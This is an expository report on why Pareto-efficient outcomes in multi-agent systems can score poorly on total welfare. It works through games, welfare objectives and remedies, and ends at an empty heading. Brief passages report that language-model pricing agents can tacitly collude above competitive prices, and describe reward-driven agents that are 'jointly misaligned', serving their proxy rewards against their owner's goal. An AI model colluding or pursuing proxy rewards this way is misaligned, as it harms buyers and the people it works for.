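# Why Pareto-efficient outcomes in multi-agent systems can have low total welfare, and mechanisms that raise it

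## Pareto efficiency, total welfare and the global objective

An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no feasible alternative makes some agent better off and none worse off. Economists use this as a minimal test of an outcome. An outcome can pass it and still do badly on another common measure, the sum of all agents' payoffs.

One item and two agents are enough to show it. Agent 1 holds the item and values it at 4. Agent 2 would value it at 7. Neither can pay the other. Moving the item would cost agent 1 its 4, so the present allocation is Pareto-efficient, with a total of 4. If agent 2 held the item the total would be 7, and that allocation is efficient too, since moving the item back would hurt agent 2. The efficiency test gives no reason to choose between them. (The ban on payments matters. If agent 2 could buy the item for 5, both would gain, and the starting allocation would no longer be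 efficient.)

Economists faced this problem first. In the 1930s the founders of a "new" welfare economics, including John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor, stopped comparing one person's utility with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, this left them with only the Pareto principle, which is of little use for judging public policies because most policies hurt somebody. In 1939 Kaldor proposed approving a change whenever the gainers could compensate the losers. Critics replied that the change already satisfies the Pareto principle if the gainers do pay, and still leaves the losers worse off if they don't. Computer scientists faced the same question in the 1990s, when they began to build software agents that negotiate for different owners. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented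 Domains*, preferred negotiation rules that lead such agents to the deal with the highest product of utilities, with the sum as a tie-breaker. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center started instead from a given "world utility" that rates the behaviour of a whole system, such as a constellation of communication satellites, and asked what each component should pursue to make that utility high.

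### Definitions and the frontier

An *agent* is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, firm, robot or trading program. The agents' choices produce a *joint outcome* $x$, and agent $i$'s *payoff* $u_i(x)$ is a number that measures how good $x$ is for that agent. A move from $x$ to $y$ is a *Pareto improvement* if $u_i(y) \ge u_i(x)$ for every agent $i$ and $u_j(y) > u_j(x)$ for at least one agent $j$. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no feasible outcome is a Pareto improvement on it.

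*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) defines efficiency for software agents in terms of total welfare. An allocation is efficient if no other allocation has a higher total and leaves every agent at least as well off. This is equivalent to the usual definition because, when nobody loses, the total rises exactly when somebody gains. Efficiency therefore means that no change could raise the total without making some agent worse off, but a change that makes one agent slightly worse off could still raise it a great deal.

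A *Nash equilibrium* is a different kind of thing: it concerns what agents will do, whatever the merits of the result. Let $s$ list everyone's strategies, and let $s_{-i}$ stand for the strategies of everyone except agent $i$. Then $s$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(s) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative strategy } s_i',$$

so that no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose agent 1 can either keep the item or hand it over. Keeping it pays 4 and handing it over pays 0, so keeping it is the only equilibrium. That equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, and its total is 3 short of the best.

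The *global objective* $G$ is the function a designer or society uses to score joint outcomes. In this report, $G$ is the sum of payoffs, or *total welfare*, unless stated otherwise. The *welfare gap* compares the best attainable value of $G$ with its value at the outcome reached, either as a difference (3 in the example) or as a ratio (7/4).

With two agents, one can plot each feasible outcome as a point, with agent 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical. An outcome is efficient if no other point lies north-east, due north or due east of it. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Evaluating outcomes* draws this plot for two farmers, Anil and Bala, who each choose between a chemical pesticide and a gentler method of pest control. If both choose the gentler method they get (3, 3), and if both use the pesticide they get (2, 2). If only Anil uses the pesticide the payoffs are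 (4, 1), and if only Bala does they are (1, 4). The game's only Nash equilibrium is (2, 2), which is inefficient because (3, 3) lies to its north-east. The other three outcomes are efficient, with a total payoff of 6 for (3, 3) and 5 for each of the other two.

When the feasible points fill a whole region, the efficient ones form its upper-right edge, the *Pareto frontier*. Legrand and Touati (2007), in *How to measure efficiency?*, study a family of such regions. In the simplest one, two agents can receive any non-negative payoffs that satisfy $u_1/10 + u_2 \le 1$. The frontier is the straight line from (10, 0), where the total is 10, to (0, 1), where the total is 1, and every point on it is efficient. The point (5, 0.4) is inefficient, because either payoff could rise without lowering the other, yet its total is 5.4. Becoming efficient therefore need not bring a group closer to a high total,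 and can even lose most of the total it had. A move from (5, 0.4) to (0, 1), for example, reaches an efficient outcome and gives the second agent 0.6 more, but the total falls from 5.4 to 1.

### Three global objectives

Three functions of the payoffs turn up again and again as global objectives. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) sets them side by side, as utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash social welfare:

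$$G_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i u_i(x), \qquad G_{\text{min}}(x) = \min_i u_i(x), \qquad G_{\text{prod}}(x) = \prod_i u_i(x).$$

The minimum is the payoff of the worst-off agent. The product, which people usually apply to positive payoffs, falls between the sum and the minimum in how much weight it gives worse-off agents. Doubling one agent's payoff makes up for halving another's, regardless of which agent has more.

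Each of the three objectives is highest at a different point on the straight-line frontier. The sum is highest at (10, 0). The product is highest at (5, 0.5), where the total is 5.5. The minimum is highest where the payoffs are equal, at about 0.91 each, for a total of 1.82. All three points are efficient, so the objectives differ only in how they trade one agent's payoff against the other's. For artificial agents, Endriss and colleagues treat the choice as a technical design decision that depends on the application. They suggest that when several owners have jointly paid for an observation satellite, each should get a fair share, which supports using the minimum. For an online marketplace whose traders owe each other nothing, they think the sum is the better measure.

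A global objective $G$ is *strictly increasing* if it rises whenever some payoff rises and none falls. Any outcome that maximises such a $G$ is Pareto efficient, but a Pareto-efficient outcome need not maximise $G$.

*Claim.* If $x$ maximises a strictly increasing $G$, then $x$ is Pareto-efficient.

*Proof.* Suppose some feasible $y$ were a Pareto improvement on $x$. Then $G(y) > G(x)$, so $x$ did not maximise $G$ after all.

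Legrand and Touati, who give this argument, point out that the minimum is not strictly increasing. Raising the payoff of an agent who is better off than the worst-off agent leaves the minimum unchanged, so (1, 2) and (1, 5) tie, although the second is a Pareto improvement on the first. The usual fix is to break ties by the second-worst-off agent, then the third, and so on, a rule called *leximin*. The product also fails to be strictly increasing when some agent's payoff is zero. In the item example one agent always ends up with nothing, so the product is 0 whether someone holds the item or they throw it away. Maximizing the product avoids this problem if some feasible outcome gives every agent a positive payoff, because the product is strictly increasing among such outcomes.

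The converse fails: in the item example, agent 1 keeping the item is efficient but does not maximise the sum. It does maximise a weighted sum, since counting agent 1's payoff double gives 8 against 7, but some efficient outcomes maximise no sum with positive weights. Suppose the only possible payoffs are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (3, 3). The point (3, 3) is efficient, but giving 10 to the agent with the larger weight, or to either agent if the weights are equal, produces a weighted sum of at least five times the total weight, while (3, 3) gives only three times. With finitely many outcomes, one can always construct a strictly increasing function of the payoffs that is highest at a chosen efficient point. For (3, 3), the minimum plus a tiny multiple of the sum works. This is of little use to a designer who has already chosen a global objective, because a function constructed afterwards to favour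 the outcome reached does not show that the outcome is best by that objective.

### Comparing one agent's payoff with another's

Pareto efficiency depends only on how each agent ranks the outcomes. Multiplying all of agent 1's payoffs by ten leaves agent 1's ranking unchanged, so the same outcomes are efficient, but it can change which outcome has the highest total. In the item example, agent 1's value rises from 4 to 40 while agent 2's stays at 7. Giving the item to agent 1 was 3 short of the best total and is now the best by 33.

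Whether the tenfold change means anything depends on where the numbers come from. In the standard theory of choice under risk, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, payoffs only represent an agent's preferences between lotteries. Multiplying them by a positive number, or adding a constant, represents the same preferences equally well. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, show how this affects measures of inefficiency by tripling one player's payoffs in a two-player game. The equilibrium stays the same, but the ratio of the best total to the equilibrium total (called the *price of anarchy* when the equilibrium is the worst one) rises from 3/2 to 13/8. The two farmers' payoffs give the same figures. At first the best total is 6, when neither farmer sprays, and the equilibrium total is 4. Tripling Anil's payoffs raises the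 best total to 13, when only Anil sprays, and the equilibrium total to 8. The corresponding ratio for the product of payoffs is 9/4 in both cases, because the factor of three cancels.

Each global objective therefore presupposes something about which comparisons between agents make sense. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, lay out the correspondence for engineers. They state it in costs; in payoffs it comes to this:

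| Global objective | What must be comparable between agents | Changes to payoffs that leave the ranking of outcomes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sizes of gains and losses | One common factor for all, plus a separate constant for each agent |
| Minimum | Who is worse off than whom | Any increasing transformation, the same for all |
| Product of gains over a fixed fallback outcome | Nothing | A separate positive factor and constant for each agent |

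The rule in the last row seems to need no comparisons between agents, but somebody must choose its fallback outcome, and a different fallback can give a different winner. A method that uses neither comparisons nor a fallback runs into Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, if there are three or more alternatives and payoffs are not comparable between agents, no method can turn every possible set of payoffs into a consistent social ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking each pair of outcomes only by the payoffs at those two outcomes, and avoiding making one agent a dictator. Methods can escape the theorem if they are allowed to compare agents' gains or which agents are worse off.

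Adding a constant to one agent's payoffs also changes the ratio between welfare totals, though not their difference. If agent 1 receives an extra 100 whoever holds the item, the totals rise from 4 and 7 to 104 and 107. The difference is still 3, but the ratio falls from 1.75 to about 1.03. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) stress that a ratio needs a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. Driving time has both, since zero minutes is a natural reference point and minutes are a common unit for all drivers.

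Adding up payoffs is easiest to justify when they are in money. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) grants that comparing incomes is unproblematic in principle, but doubts that income is always the morally relevant thing to compare. Hall and colleagues give an engineering example in which a grid operator must curtail the output of identical rooftop solar systems on the same tariff. A lost unit of power plausibly counts the same for every owner, so the operator can minimise the total loss.

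A second justification for using a global objective is that the system's designer has one. In Wolpert and Tumer's framework, the world utility comes from outside the system, so nobody has to compare one satellite's satisfaction with another's. The designer scores the system on what they want from it, such as good scientific data or fast routing. This seems unproblematic for most engineered systems, but it doesn't extend to cases where the agents act for people with interests of their own.

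Failing both, people can agree on a normalisation, such as scaling each agent's payoffs so that its worst outcome counts 0 and its best counts 1. Arrow called this rule "extremely unsatisfactory", because adding or removing an option that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Hall and colleagues give an example with costs, where lower is better. Two outcomes have costs of (2, 4) and (4, 2) for a pair of agents, and a third has costs of (3, 3). The first two outcomes tie when each agent's costs are divided by the range of those costs. If only the third outcome changes, to (1, 8), the first beats the second. Gonczarowski and Segev avoid part of the problem by measuring each agent's range over the Pareto frontier only, so that dominated options have no effect, and they derive this scaling from six axioms. In the item example, each agent's payoff on the frontier ranges from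 not having the item to having it, so under their method holding the item counts 1 for either agent, and both allocations have an inefficiency of zero. The gap of 3 exists only if agent 1's 4 and agent 2's 7 are already in the same unit.

Some economists have denied that human satisfaction could be measured in a common unit. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people", and Arrow built his theory on the same view in 1951. List agrees that observable evidence does not settle how much one person's gain weighs against another's, but he argues that comparisons can rest on a moral judgement or on an agreed link between utility and something observable. He compares this to the work of translators, who rely on conventions because evidence does not settle a unique translation between two languages. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with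 approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that without any such comparisons every Pareto-efficient outcome is as desirable as every other, but that even very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the choice considerably.

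## Four simple games in which efficient outcomes score badly

Designers of multi-agent systems often assume that the whole system improves when one agent does better. Jensen and Lesser (2002), in *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, call this the "local improvement assumption" and add the condition that the performance of all the other agents stays the same. Under that condition, the assumption is true when the system's score is the sum of payoffs. But the condition seldom holds, because an agent that finds a better action for itself usually changes what the others get. It never holds at a Pareto-efficient outcome, where every change that helps one agent hurts another, so the total rises only if the gains exceed the losses.

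A group can end up at an efficient outcome with a low score for at least four reasons. It is useful to separate them because a remedy for one may not help with another, or may even make it worse.

### Unequal stakes: the keep-or-yield game

Agent 1 controls a machine that agent 2 could put to much better use. Agent 1 decides whether to keep the machine for the day or yield it. At the same time, agent 2 decides whether to take on a small job, which it can do by hand, or a large one, which needs the machine. Payoffs are in a common unit, say hundreds of dollars, with agent 1's listed first. The agents cannot pay each other.

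| | Agent 2: Small | Agent 2: Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Keep** | (4, 1), total 5 | (3, 0), total 3 |
| **Agent 1: Yield** | (0, 1), total 1 | (1, 12), total 13 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that one action *strictly dominates* another if it gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the others do. Keep strictly dominates Yield because it gives agent 1 a payoff of 4 rather than 0 if agent 2 takes the small job, and 3 rather than 1 if agent 2 takes the large one. Agent 2 has no dominant action, since Large is better when agent 1 yields and Small is better when agent 1 keeps. But agent 2 can work out that agent 1 will keep the machine, in which case Small gives agent 2 a payoff of 1 and Large gives it 0. So (4, 1) is the only Nash equilibrium. Randomising adds no others, because putting any probability on Yield lowers agent 1's expected payoff.

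The equilibrium is also Pareto-efficient. Agent 1's highest possible payoff is 4, and only the equilibrium gives it that much, so every other outcome makes agent 1 worse off. This includes lotteries over the four cells, because a lottery gives agent 1 a weighted average of 4, 3, 0 and 1, which is below 4 unless the cell worth 4 is certain. Lotteries also don't raise the best attainable total above 13. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, a study of games that machines play on people's behalf, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) prove that some outcome without randomness always attains the best expected total.

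So the group reaches a total of 5 when 13 is available, a welfare gap of 8. Suppose the agents began at (1, 12). Agent 1 would take the machine back, which would raise its own payoff from 1 to 3 but cut agent 2's from 12 to 0, bringing the total down to 3. Agent 2 would then switch to the small job, which adds 1 to each payoff and brings the total to 5. Each move helps the agent that makes it, but together they lower the total by 8.

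Talking won't fix this, because agent 1 does better by keeping the machine even if both agents know the whole table and agree that 13 is more than 5. Changing the order of play doesn't help either. If agent 1 moves first, it keeps the machine because it gets 4 that way and only 1 from yielding. If agent 2 moves first and commits to the large job, agent 1 still keeps the machine because it gets 3 instead of 1.

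Agent 1 would lose 3 by moving to the best outcome and agent 2 would gain 11, but agent 2 cannot transfer any of that gain to agent 1. If it could, any payment between 3 and 11 would leave both of them better off. A payment of 6, for example, would give them payoffs of (7, 6). The equilibrium would then no longer be efficient, as in the earlier single-item example.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, discusses a real dispute with this structure, the English case of *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879). A confectioner in Wigmore Street had used two large mortars for decades when a doctor in the next street built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. The noise stopped the doctor from listening to patients' chests. Running the mortars harmed the doctor and stopping them would harm the confectioner, so without payments both arrangements were efficient. Coase saw the economic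 question as whether the mortars added more to the confectioner's income than they took from the doctor's. The court ordered the confectioner to stop, and Coase thought the judges seemed unaware that this comparison mattered.

Jensen and Lesser use the term *blocking* for this pattern in computing and in nature. An agent occupies a role that only a limited number of agents can fill, which prevents another arrangement of agents and roles in which the system would do better. Their examples include ecological niches and jobs in an organisation.

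Another of their examples, which they class as a tragedy of the commons, shows why it matters that keep-or-yield passes the test with lotteries. A processor has 100 units of capacity and loses 2 units for each agent that uses it. With ten agents, each gets the 8 units it needs, for 80 units of useful work. If an eleventh joins, useful work falls to 78 units, or about 7.09 each if they share equally. Shutting out any one agent would hurt that agent, so sharing among all eleven looks efficient. But if a different agent sat out each round, all eleven would be better off, averaging 80/11, or about 7.27 units each. Taking turns recovers the whole loss without any payment, whereas in keep-or-yield, agent 1 is worse off in every round in which it gives up the machine.

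### Several efficient equilibria

The best outcome is unstable in keep-or-yield, but in other games it is stable and the agents have settled on a different one. Suppose two agents can work together only if they adopt the same technical standard, A or B.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | (9, 2), total 11 | (0, 0), total 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | (0, 0), total 0 | (3, 4), total 7 |

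Both matching outcomes are equilibria, since an agent that changes standard alone gets 0. Both are also efficient, whether or not lotteries over outcomes are allowed, because agent 1 gets its highest payoff only when both use A and agent 2 gets its highest only when both use B. If both use B, the total is 7 and the welfare gap is 4. A joint move to A would raise agent 1's payoff by 6 and lower agent 2's by only 2, but agent 2 has no reason to agree to it.

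Unlike in keep-or-yield, nobody would have to keep paying or policing agent 2 once both agents were on A, because it gets 2 by staying and 0 by leaving. The only problem is getting both agents onto A. Whichever agent can commit first gets the standard it prefers, so chance differences in timing can decide whether the total is 11 or 7.

Jensen and Lesser describe this as *lock-in*. When agents gain by conforming to one another, small initial differences can decide which convention prevails, even if the group would have been better off had everyone adopted a different one.

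Total welfare is lower if the agents fail to settle on a standard than if they settle on the worse one. The game has a third equilibrium, in which agent 1 chooses A with probability 2/3 and agent 2 chooses A with probability 1/4. These probabilities leave each agent indifferent between its two options. The agents fail to match with probability 7/12, and their expected payoffs are 2.25 and about 1.33, for a total of about 3.6. This outcome is inefficient because either standard would give both agents more.

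Nehzati (2026), in *No Welfare Ties Between Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria*, proves that in a large class of games, different equilibria without randomness typically have different total welfare. In these games, each of $n$ players chooses $d$ numbers from a range that excludes its endpoints, and payoffs vary smoothly with the choices. At such an equilibrium, no player can gain by slightly changing any of its own numbers, which gives $nd$ equations. A pair of equilibria therefore has $2nd$ unknowns and must satisfy $2nd$ equations. Requiring equal total welfare adds one more equation, and $2nd+1$ equations in $2nd$ unknowns have no solution except by coincidence. Nehzati shows that almost any small change to the payoffs removes the coincidence. Typically, then, at most one such equilibrium has the highest total welfare. The same holds if total welfare is replaced by any fixed weighted sum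 of payoffs.

The theorem doesn't show how large the difference is, and it doesn't directly cover games with a short list of actions, such as the choice between A and B. Nehzati also cites a 1986 result by Pradeep Dubey that limits how far one can generalise from small tables. It concerns smooth games in which each player divides a fixed amount among several options. Equilibria in which every player splits its amount between at least two options are typically inefficient. Efficient equilibria like those above therefore depend partly on all-or-nothing choices. When agents can adjust by degrees, an equilibrium will often leave room for improvements that hurt nobody, and total welfare may still be below its maximum after those improvements are made.

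Even the best equilibrium can have a lower total than another efficient outcome. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how artificial agents learn from rewards, illustrates Pareto efficiency with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 6 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. The outcomes (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7) are all efficient, with totals of 9, 12 and 9. But (6, 6) is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain 1 by driving straight on. The two equilibria without randomness are the unequal outcomes, which each total 3 less than (6, 6). Chicken therefore combines the problem of settling on an outcome with the problem that the best outcome is not an equilibrium.

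### People outside the agreement

So far the global objective has counted only the agents who make the choices, but other people often bear the consequences. For example, two sellers can agree on a high price or a low one, and the buyers have no say.

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Buyers | Sellers' total | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both price high** | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| **Both price low** | 6 | 6 | 20 | 12 | 32 |

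If we count only the sellers, the high price is efficient and the low price is not. The high price also maximises their joint profit, so no bargaining or payment between them would lead them away from it. When the price moves from low to high, the sellers gain 8 and the buyers lose 15. The difference of 7 is the value of sales that no longer take place, because some buyers who would have paid the low price don't buy at the high one.

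The high-price outcome, (10, 10, 5), is still efficient when the buyers are counted, because a return to the low price would take 4 from each seller. It is worse only in total welfare. In principle, the buyers could pay the sellers to lower their prices. If they paid each seller 5, the sellers would end up with 11 each and the buyers with 10, so everyone would be better off than under the high price. But the buyers may be thousands of people who each lose a little, and somebody would have to organise them, collect the money and make sure the sellers kept their word.

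Here an agreement between the two sellers lowers the total from 32 to 25, whereas in keep-or-yield an agreement with payments between the two agents would raise it from 5 to 13. The more reliably the sellers can keep their agreement, the longer the loss lasts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats *collusion* as the case in which cooperation itself is undesirable, because two or more parties cooperate, usually in secret, at the expense of others. Collusion can be explicit, when the parties communicate, or tacit, when they don't. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), pricing agents built on language models can settle on prices above the competitive level by themselves.

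### Rewards that are poor proxies

The sellers' profits count towards total welfare, but when a designer builds the agents, their payoffs may have no value of their own. They may only be rewards that the designer chose in the hope that agents pursuing them would do something useful.

Suppose a warehouse owner wants urgent orders to leave on time but rewards two robots for the number of boxes they move. Under plan P, the robots concentrate on light, nearby boxes. Under plan Q, they fetch the boxes that the urgent orders need, which takes longer. The global objective $G$ is the value to the owner of the orders that leave on time.

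| | Robot 1's reward | Robot 2's reward | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan P** | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Plan Q** | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Plan P is a Pareto improvement on plan Q for the robots. If they start with Q and then learn to coordinate better, they move to their Pareto frontier and $G$ falls from 10 to 2. The earlier proof that the best outcome is always efficient doesn't apply because it requires $G$ to be strictly increasing in the rewards, and here $G$ falls even though both rewards rise by 1.

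Jensen and Lesser briefly mention a poorly designed measure of local performance as one of the simple ways in which the local improvement assumption fails, before turning to lock-in, blocking and other failures. With several agents, this failure is easy to misread, because robots that never get in each other's way and always find the plan that suits them both would look well coordinated even if their performance measure were poor. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* widens the notion of collusion to include such cases. The usual definitions assume parties who are tempted to compete, as sellers are. Agents whose interests already coincide have no such temptation, but their cooperation can still be harmful if they are "jointly misaligned".

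The sellers' game is formally the same as the robots' game. Moving from the low price to the high one takes the sellers to their own frontier, but $G$, the total with buyers included, falls from 32 to 25. In practice, the two games differ in what can be changed. The sellers own their profits and will resist losing them, and the buyers have their own interests and could in principle join the bargain. The robots' rewards belong to nobody, and the robots' owner can rewrite them overnight.

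### How the prisoner's dilemma differs

Readers who know one game about individual choice and collective loss usually know the prisoner's dilemma, and it is tempting to file all of the above under that name. That would be a mistake. With the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use, the game looks like this:

| | Agent 2: Cooperate | Agent 2: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Cooperate** | (2, 2), total 4 | (0, 3), total 3 |
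| **Agent 1: Defect** | (3, 0), total 3 | (1, 1), total 2 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. Defecting strictly dominates, because an agent that defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection, with payoffs (1, 1), is therefore the only equilibrium. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient. The same is true of the two farmers' game in the previous section, which is this game with 1 added to every payoff.

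CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* defines a prisoners' dilemma as a game whose dominant-strategy equilibrium is inefficient because another outcome gives every player a higher payoff. Keep-or-yield doesn't fit this definition, because agent 2 has no dominant action and no outcome gives both agents a higher payoff than the equilibrium.

Lotteries need a separate check. Call the payoff for mutual cooperation $R$, the payoff for defecting alone $T$ and the payoff for cooperating alone $S$. When both players face the same payoffs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), mutual cooperation stays efficient under randomised play if

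$$R \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(T+S).$$

Here $R$ is 2 and the average of 3 and 0 is 1.5, so the condition holds. If a lone defector received 5 instead of 3, the average would be 2.5, and two agents who took turns defecting would both do better than two who always cooperated.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents would sign a promise to cooperate without being paid to, but each could then gain 1 by breaking it. In keep-or-yield, agent 1 would refuse to sign. Some results about social dilemmas therefore don't apply to keep-or-yield. For example, Tewolde and colleagues prove that several mechanisms, including repeated play and contracts, can support any outcome that pays every player more than some equilibrium of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, (2, 2) is such an outcome, but keep-or-yield has none.

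Avoiding mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't guarantee a high total either. The outcome (3, 0) is efficient, but its total is 1 below the best. The total can also leave out people the outcome affects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the prisoners have robbed a bank, and if both stay silent they get only token sentences for possessing firearms. That is better for the two of them, but the prosecutor designs the offer to prevent it. A global objective that also counted the bank and its customers might well rank mutual silence below the outcome the prosecutor wants.

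### Which remedy fits which cause

In a prisoner's dilemma, enforceable promises are enough to secure cooperation. Martin's *Interests, power, and multilateralism* draws a similar distinction for relations between states: multilateral norms and organisations can work for coordination problems, such as choosing a common standard, but not for collaboration problems, in which each side is tempted to break the agreement.

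In **Unequal stakes**, agent 2 has to pay agent 1 at least 3 to give up the machine. The payment has to be conditional on agent 1 giving it up, or agent 1 could take the money and keep working. Where the agents can't arrange this themselves, a designer can change the payoffs. A tax of 5 on keeping the machine would reduce agent 1's payoffs from Keep to −1 and −2, so agent 1 would yield, agent 2 would take the large job and the total would be 13. Agent 1 would be worse off, with a payoff of 1 instead of 4.

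When a game has **several efficient equilibria**, the players need something that shifts both agents' expectations at once, such as a convention, a public signal or a recommendation from a source they both trust. Once each agent expects the other to use standard A, neither needs a further reason to use it. If agent 2 still holds out for B, a single payment of between 2 and 6 would persuade it to accept A. In Chicken, reaching (6, 6) takes enforcement as well as a recommendation to swerve, because a driver who expects the other to swerve would rather drive on.

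**People outside the agreement** need somebody to act for them. Contracts and payments between the sellers would only make the high price easier to sustain. Charging each seller more than 4 for pricing high would make them prefer the low price, and so would a large enough fine if the authorities could detect the agreement. Including the buyers in the bargain would also work if they were few enough to organise.

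**Rewards that are poor proxies** need to be replaced. If the warehouse owner set each robot's reward equal to $G$, each robot would get 10 under plan Q and only 2 under plan P, so their skill at finding a plan that suits them both would benefit the owner. Under the current rewards, better communication or bargaining would only help the robots reach plan P sooner.

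## How large the gap can be, and when it matters

The definition of Pareto efficiency doesn't limit the welfare gap. In keep-or-yield, agent 2's best payoff could be 12,000 instead of 12, and the equilibrium with a total of 5 would still be efficient. Any bound on the gap therefore needs an assumption that limits how large one agent's stakes can be.

### Dividing goods that cannot be split

*The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studies $n$ agents dividing a set of indivisible goods. An agent's payoff is the sum of its values for the goods it gets, and each agent's values for all the goods add up to 1. No agent can get more than 1, so the total payoff can't exceed $n$.

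*Claim.* Every Pareto-efficient allocation has a total of at least $1/n$.

*Proof.* It is enough to show that some agent gets at least $1/n$. Suppose every agent gets less. An agent's values for the $n$ bundles add up to 1, so it values at least one bundle at $1/n$ or more, and that bundle belongs to another agent. Draw an arrow from each agent to the owner of such a bundle. Every agent has an arrow leaving it, so following the arrows eventually leads round a loop. Let each agent in the loop take the bundle of the agent its arrow points to. Everyone in the loop gains and everyone else keeps what they had, so the original allocation was not efficient.

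The best total is at most $n$ and the worst efficient total is at least $1/n$, so the ratio between them is at most $n^2$. A two-agent case shows how an efficient allocation can have a total close to $1/n$.

| | Good a | Good b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's value** | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| **Agent 2's value** | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If agent 1 holds good a and agent 2 holds good b, the total is 0.52. Swapping the goods would raise it to 1.48, but agent 1 would lose 0.02. Giving both goods to one agent would leave the other with nothing. The allocation is therefore Pareto-efficient, even though the swap would multiply the total by about 2.8. As agent 1's two values approach each other and agent 2's value for good b approaches zero, this factor approaches 3.

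For two agents, the ratio of the best total to the total of any efficient allocation can't exceed 3. Suppose the best allocation gives one agent $x$ and the other $y$, with $x \ge y$. Any efficient allocation gives at least one agent $y$ or more, since otherwise the best allocation would be a Pareto improvement on it. Its total is therefore at least $y$, and it is also at least 1/2 by the claim above. Since $x$ is at most 1, the ratio is at most $(1+y)/\max(y, 1/2)$, which peaks at 3 when $y$ is 1/2.

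With more agents, one agent's slight preference can block a change that would help all the others. Agent 1 likes good 1 slightly more than the other goods. Agent 2 wants good 1 and gets almost nothing from good 2, agent 3 wants good 2 and gets almost nothing from good 3, and so on. If each agent holds the good with its own number, the total is barely above $1/n$. If agent 1 took the last good instead, every other agent could have the good it wants, and the total would be close to $n - 1 + 1/n$. The ratio of the second total to the first approaches $n^2 - n + 1$, or 91 for ten agents.

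These examples depend on ruling out lotteries. In the two-agent case, if agent 1 gets both goods with probability 4% and the agents swap goods otherwise, agent 1 expects 0.5104 and agent 2 expects 0.9504, so both do better than before. With lotteries, the lowest possible total for an efficient outcome rises from $1/n$ to 1. The expected payoffs form a convex region with flat faces, and each efficient point maximises some weighted sum of payoffs. We can scale the weights so that the largest is 1. Giving every good to the agent with that weight produces a weighted sum of 1, so the efficient point's weighted sum must be at least 1. Its unweighted total is at least as large, because no weight exceeds 1. The welfare loss is therefore at most a factor of $n$. It can approach $n$ if one agent holds everything and values each good a little, while each of the others places a high value on a different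 good.

All of this also depends on the normalisation, which by itself would remove the gap in the earlier single-item example.

### A fair rule that loses a factor of N

The low totals above come from clearly unfair allocations, but a rule known for its fairness can also produce a low total. Legrand and Touati give an example using the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the highest product of payoffs (measured here from a fallback of zero for everyone).

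Suppose $N$ programs share a computer. With the whole machine to itself, program 1 finishes $M$ tasks an hour, where $M$ is large, and each of the others finishes one. If payoffs are tasks per hour, the feasible ones satisfy

$$\frac{u_1}{M} + u_2 + \dots + u_N \le 1,$$

where each term on the left is one program's share of machine time. The product of payoffs is $M$ times the product of the shares. Shares that add up to 1 have the highest product when they are equal, so the rule gives every program $1/N$ of the time. Program 1 finishes $M/N$ tasks and each of the others finishes $1/N$. The best total is $M$, with program 1 running alone, so the ratio is

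$$\frac{M}{(M+N-1)/N} = \frac{MN}{M+N-1},$$

which approaches $N$ as $M$ grows. With ten programs and $M = 1{,}000$, it is about 9.9. Maximising the minimum does far worse. It slows program 1 down until all ten finish about 0.11 tasks an hour, for a loss of a factor of 900, and this factor has no limit as $M$ grows.

The size of the loss depends on counting a light task and a heavy task equally. If each program's payoff were instead its speed as a fraction of its speed when running alone, the payoffs would add up to 1 whenever the machine was fully used, and the equal split would lose nothing.

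Legrand and Touati also prove that a rule which maximises one objective can lower another when new options appear. For example, if (9, 1) is the only option, the total is 10. If (4, 4) becomes available, the product rule switches to it because its product is 16 rather than 9, and the total falls to 8.

### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

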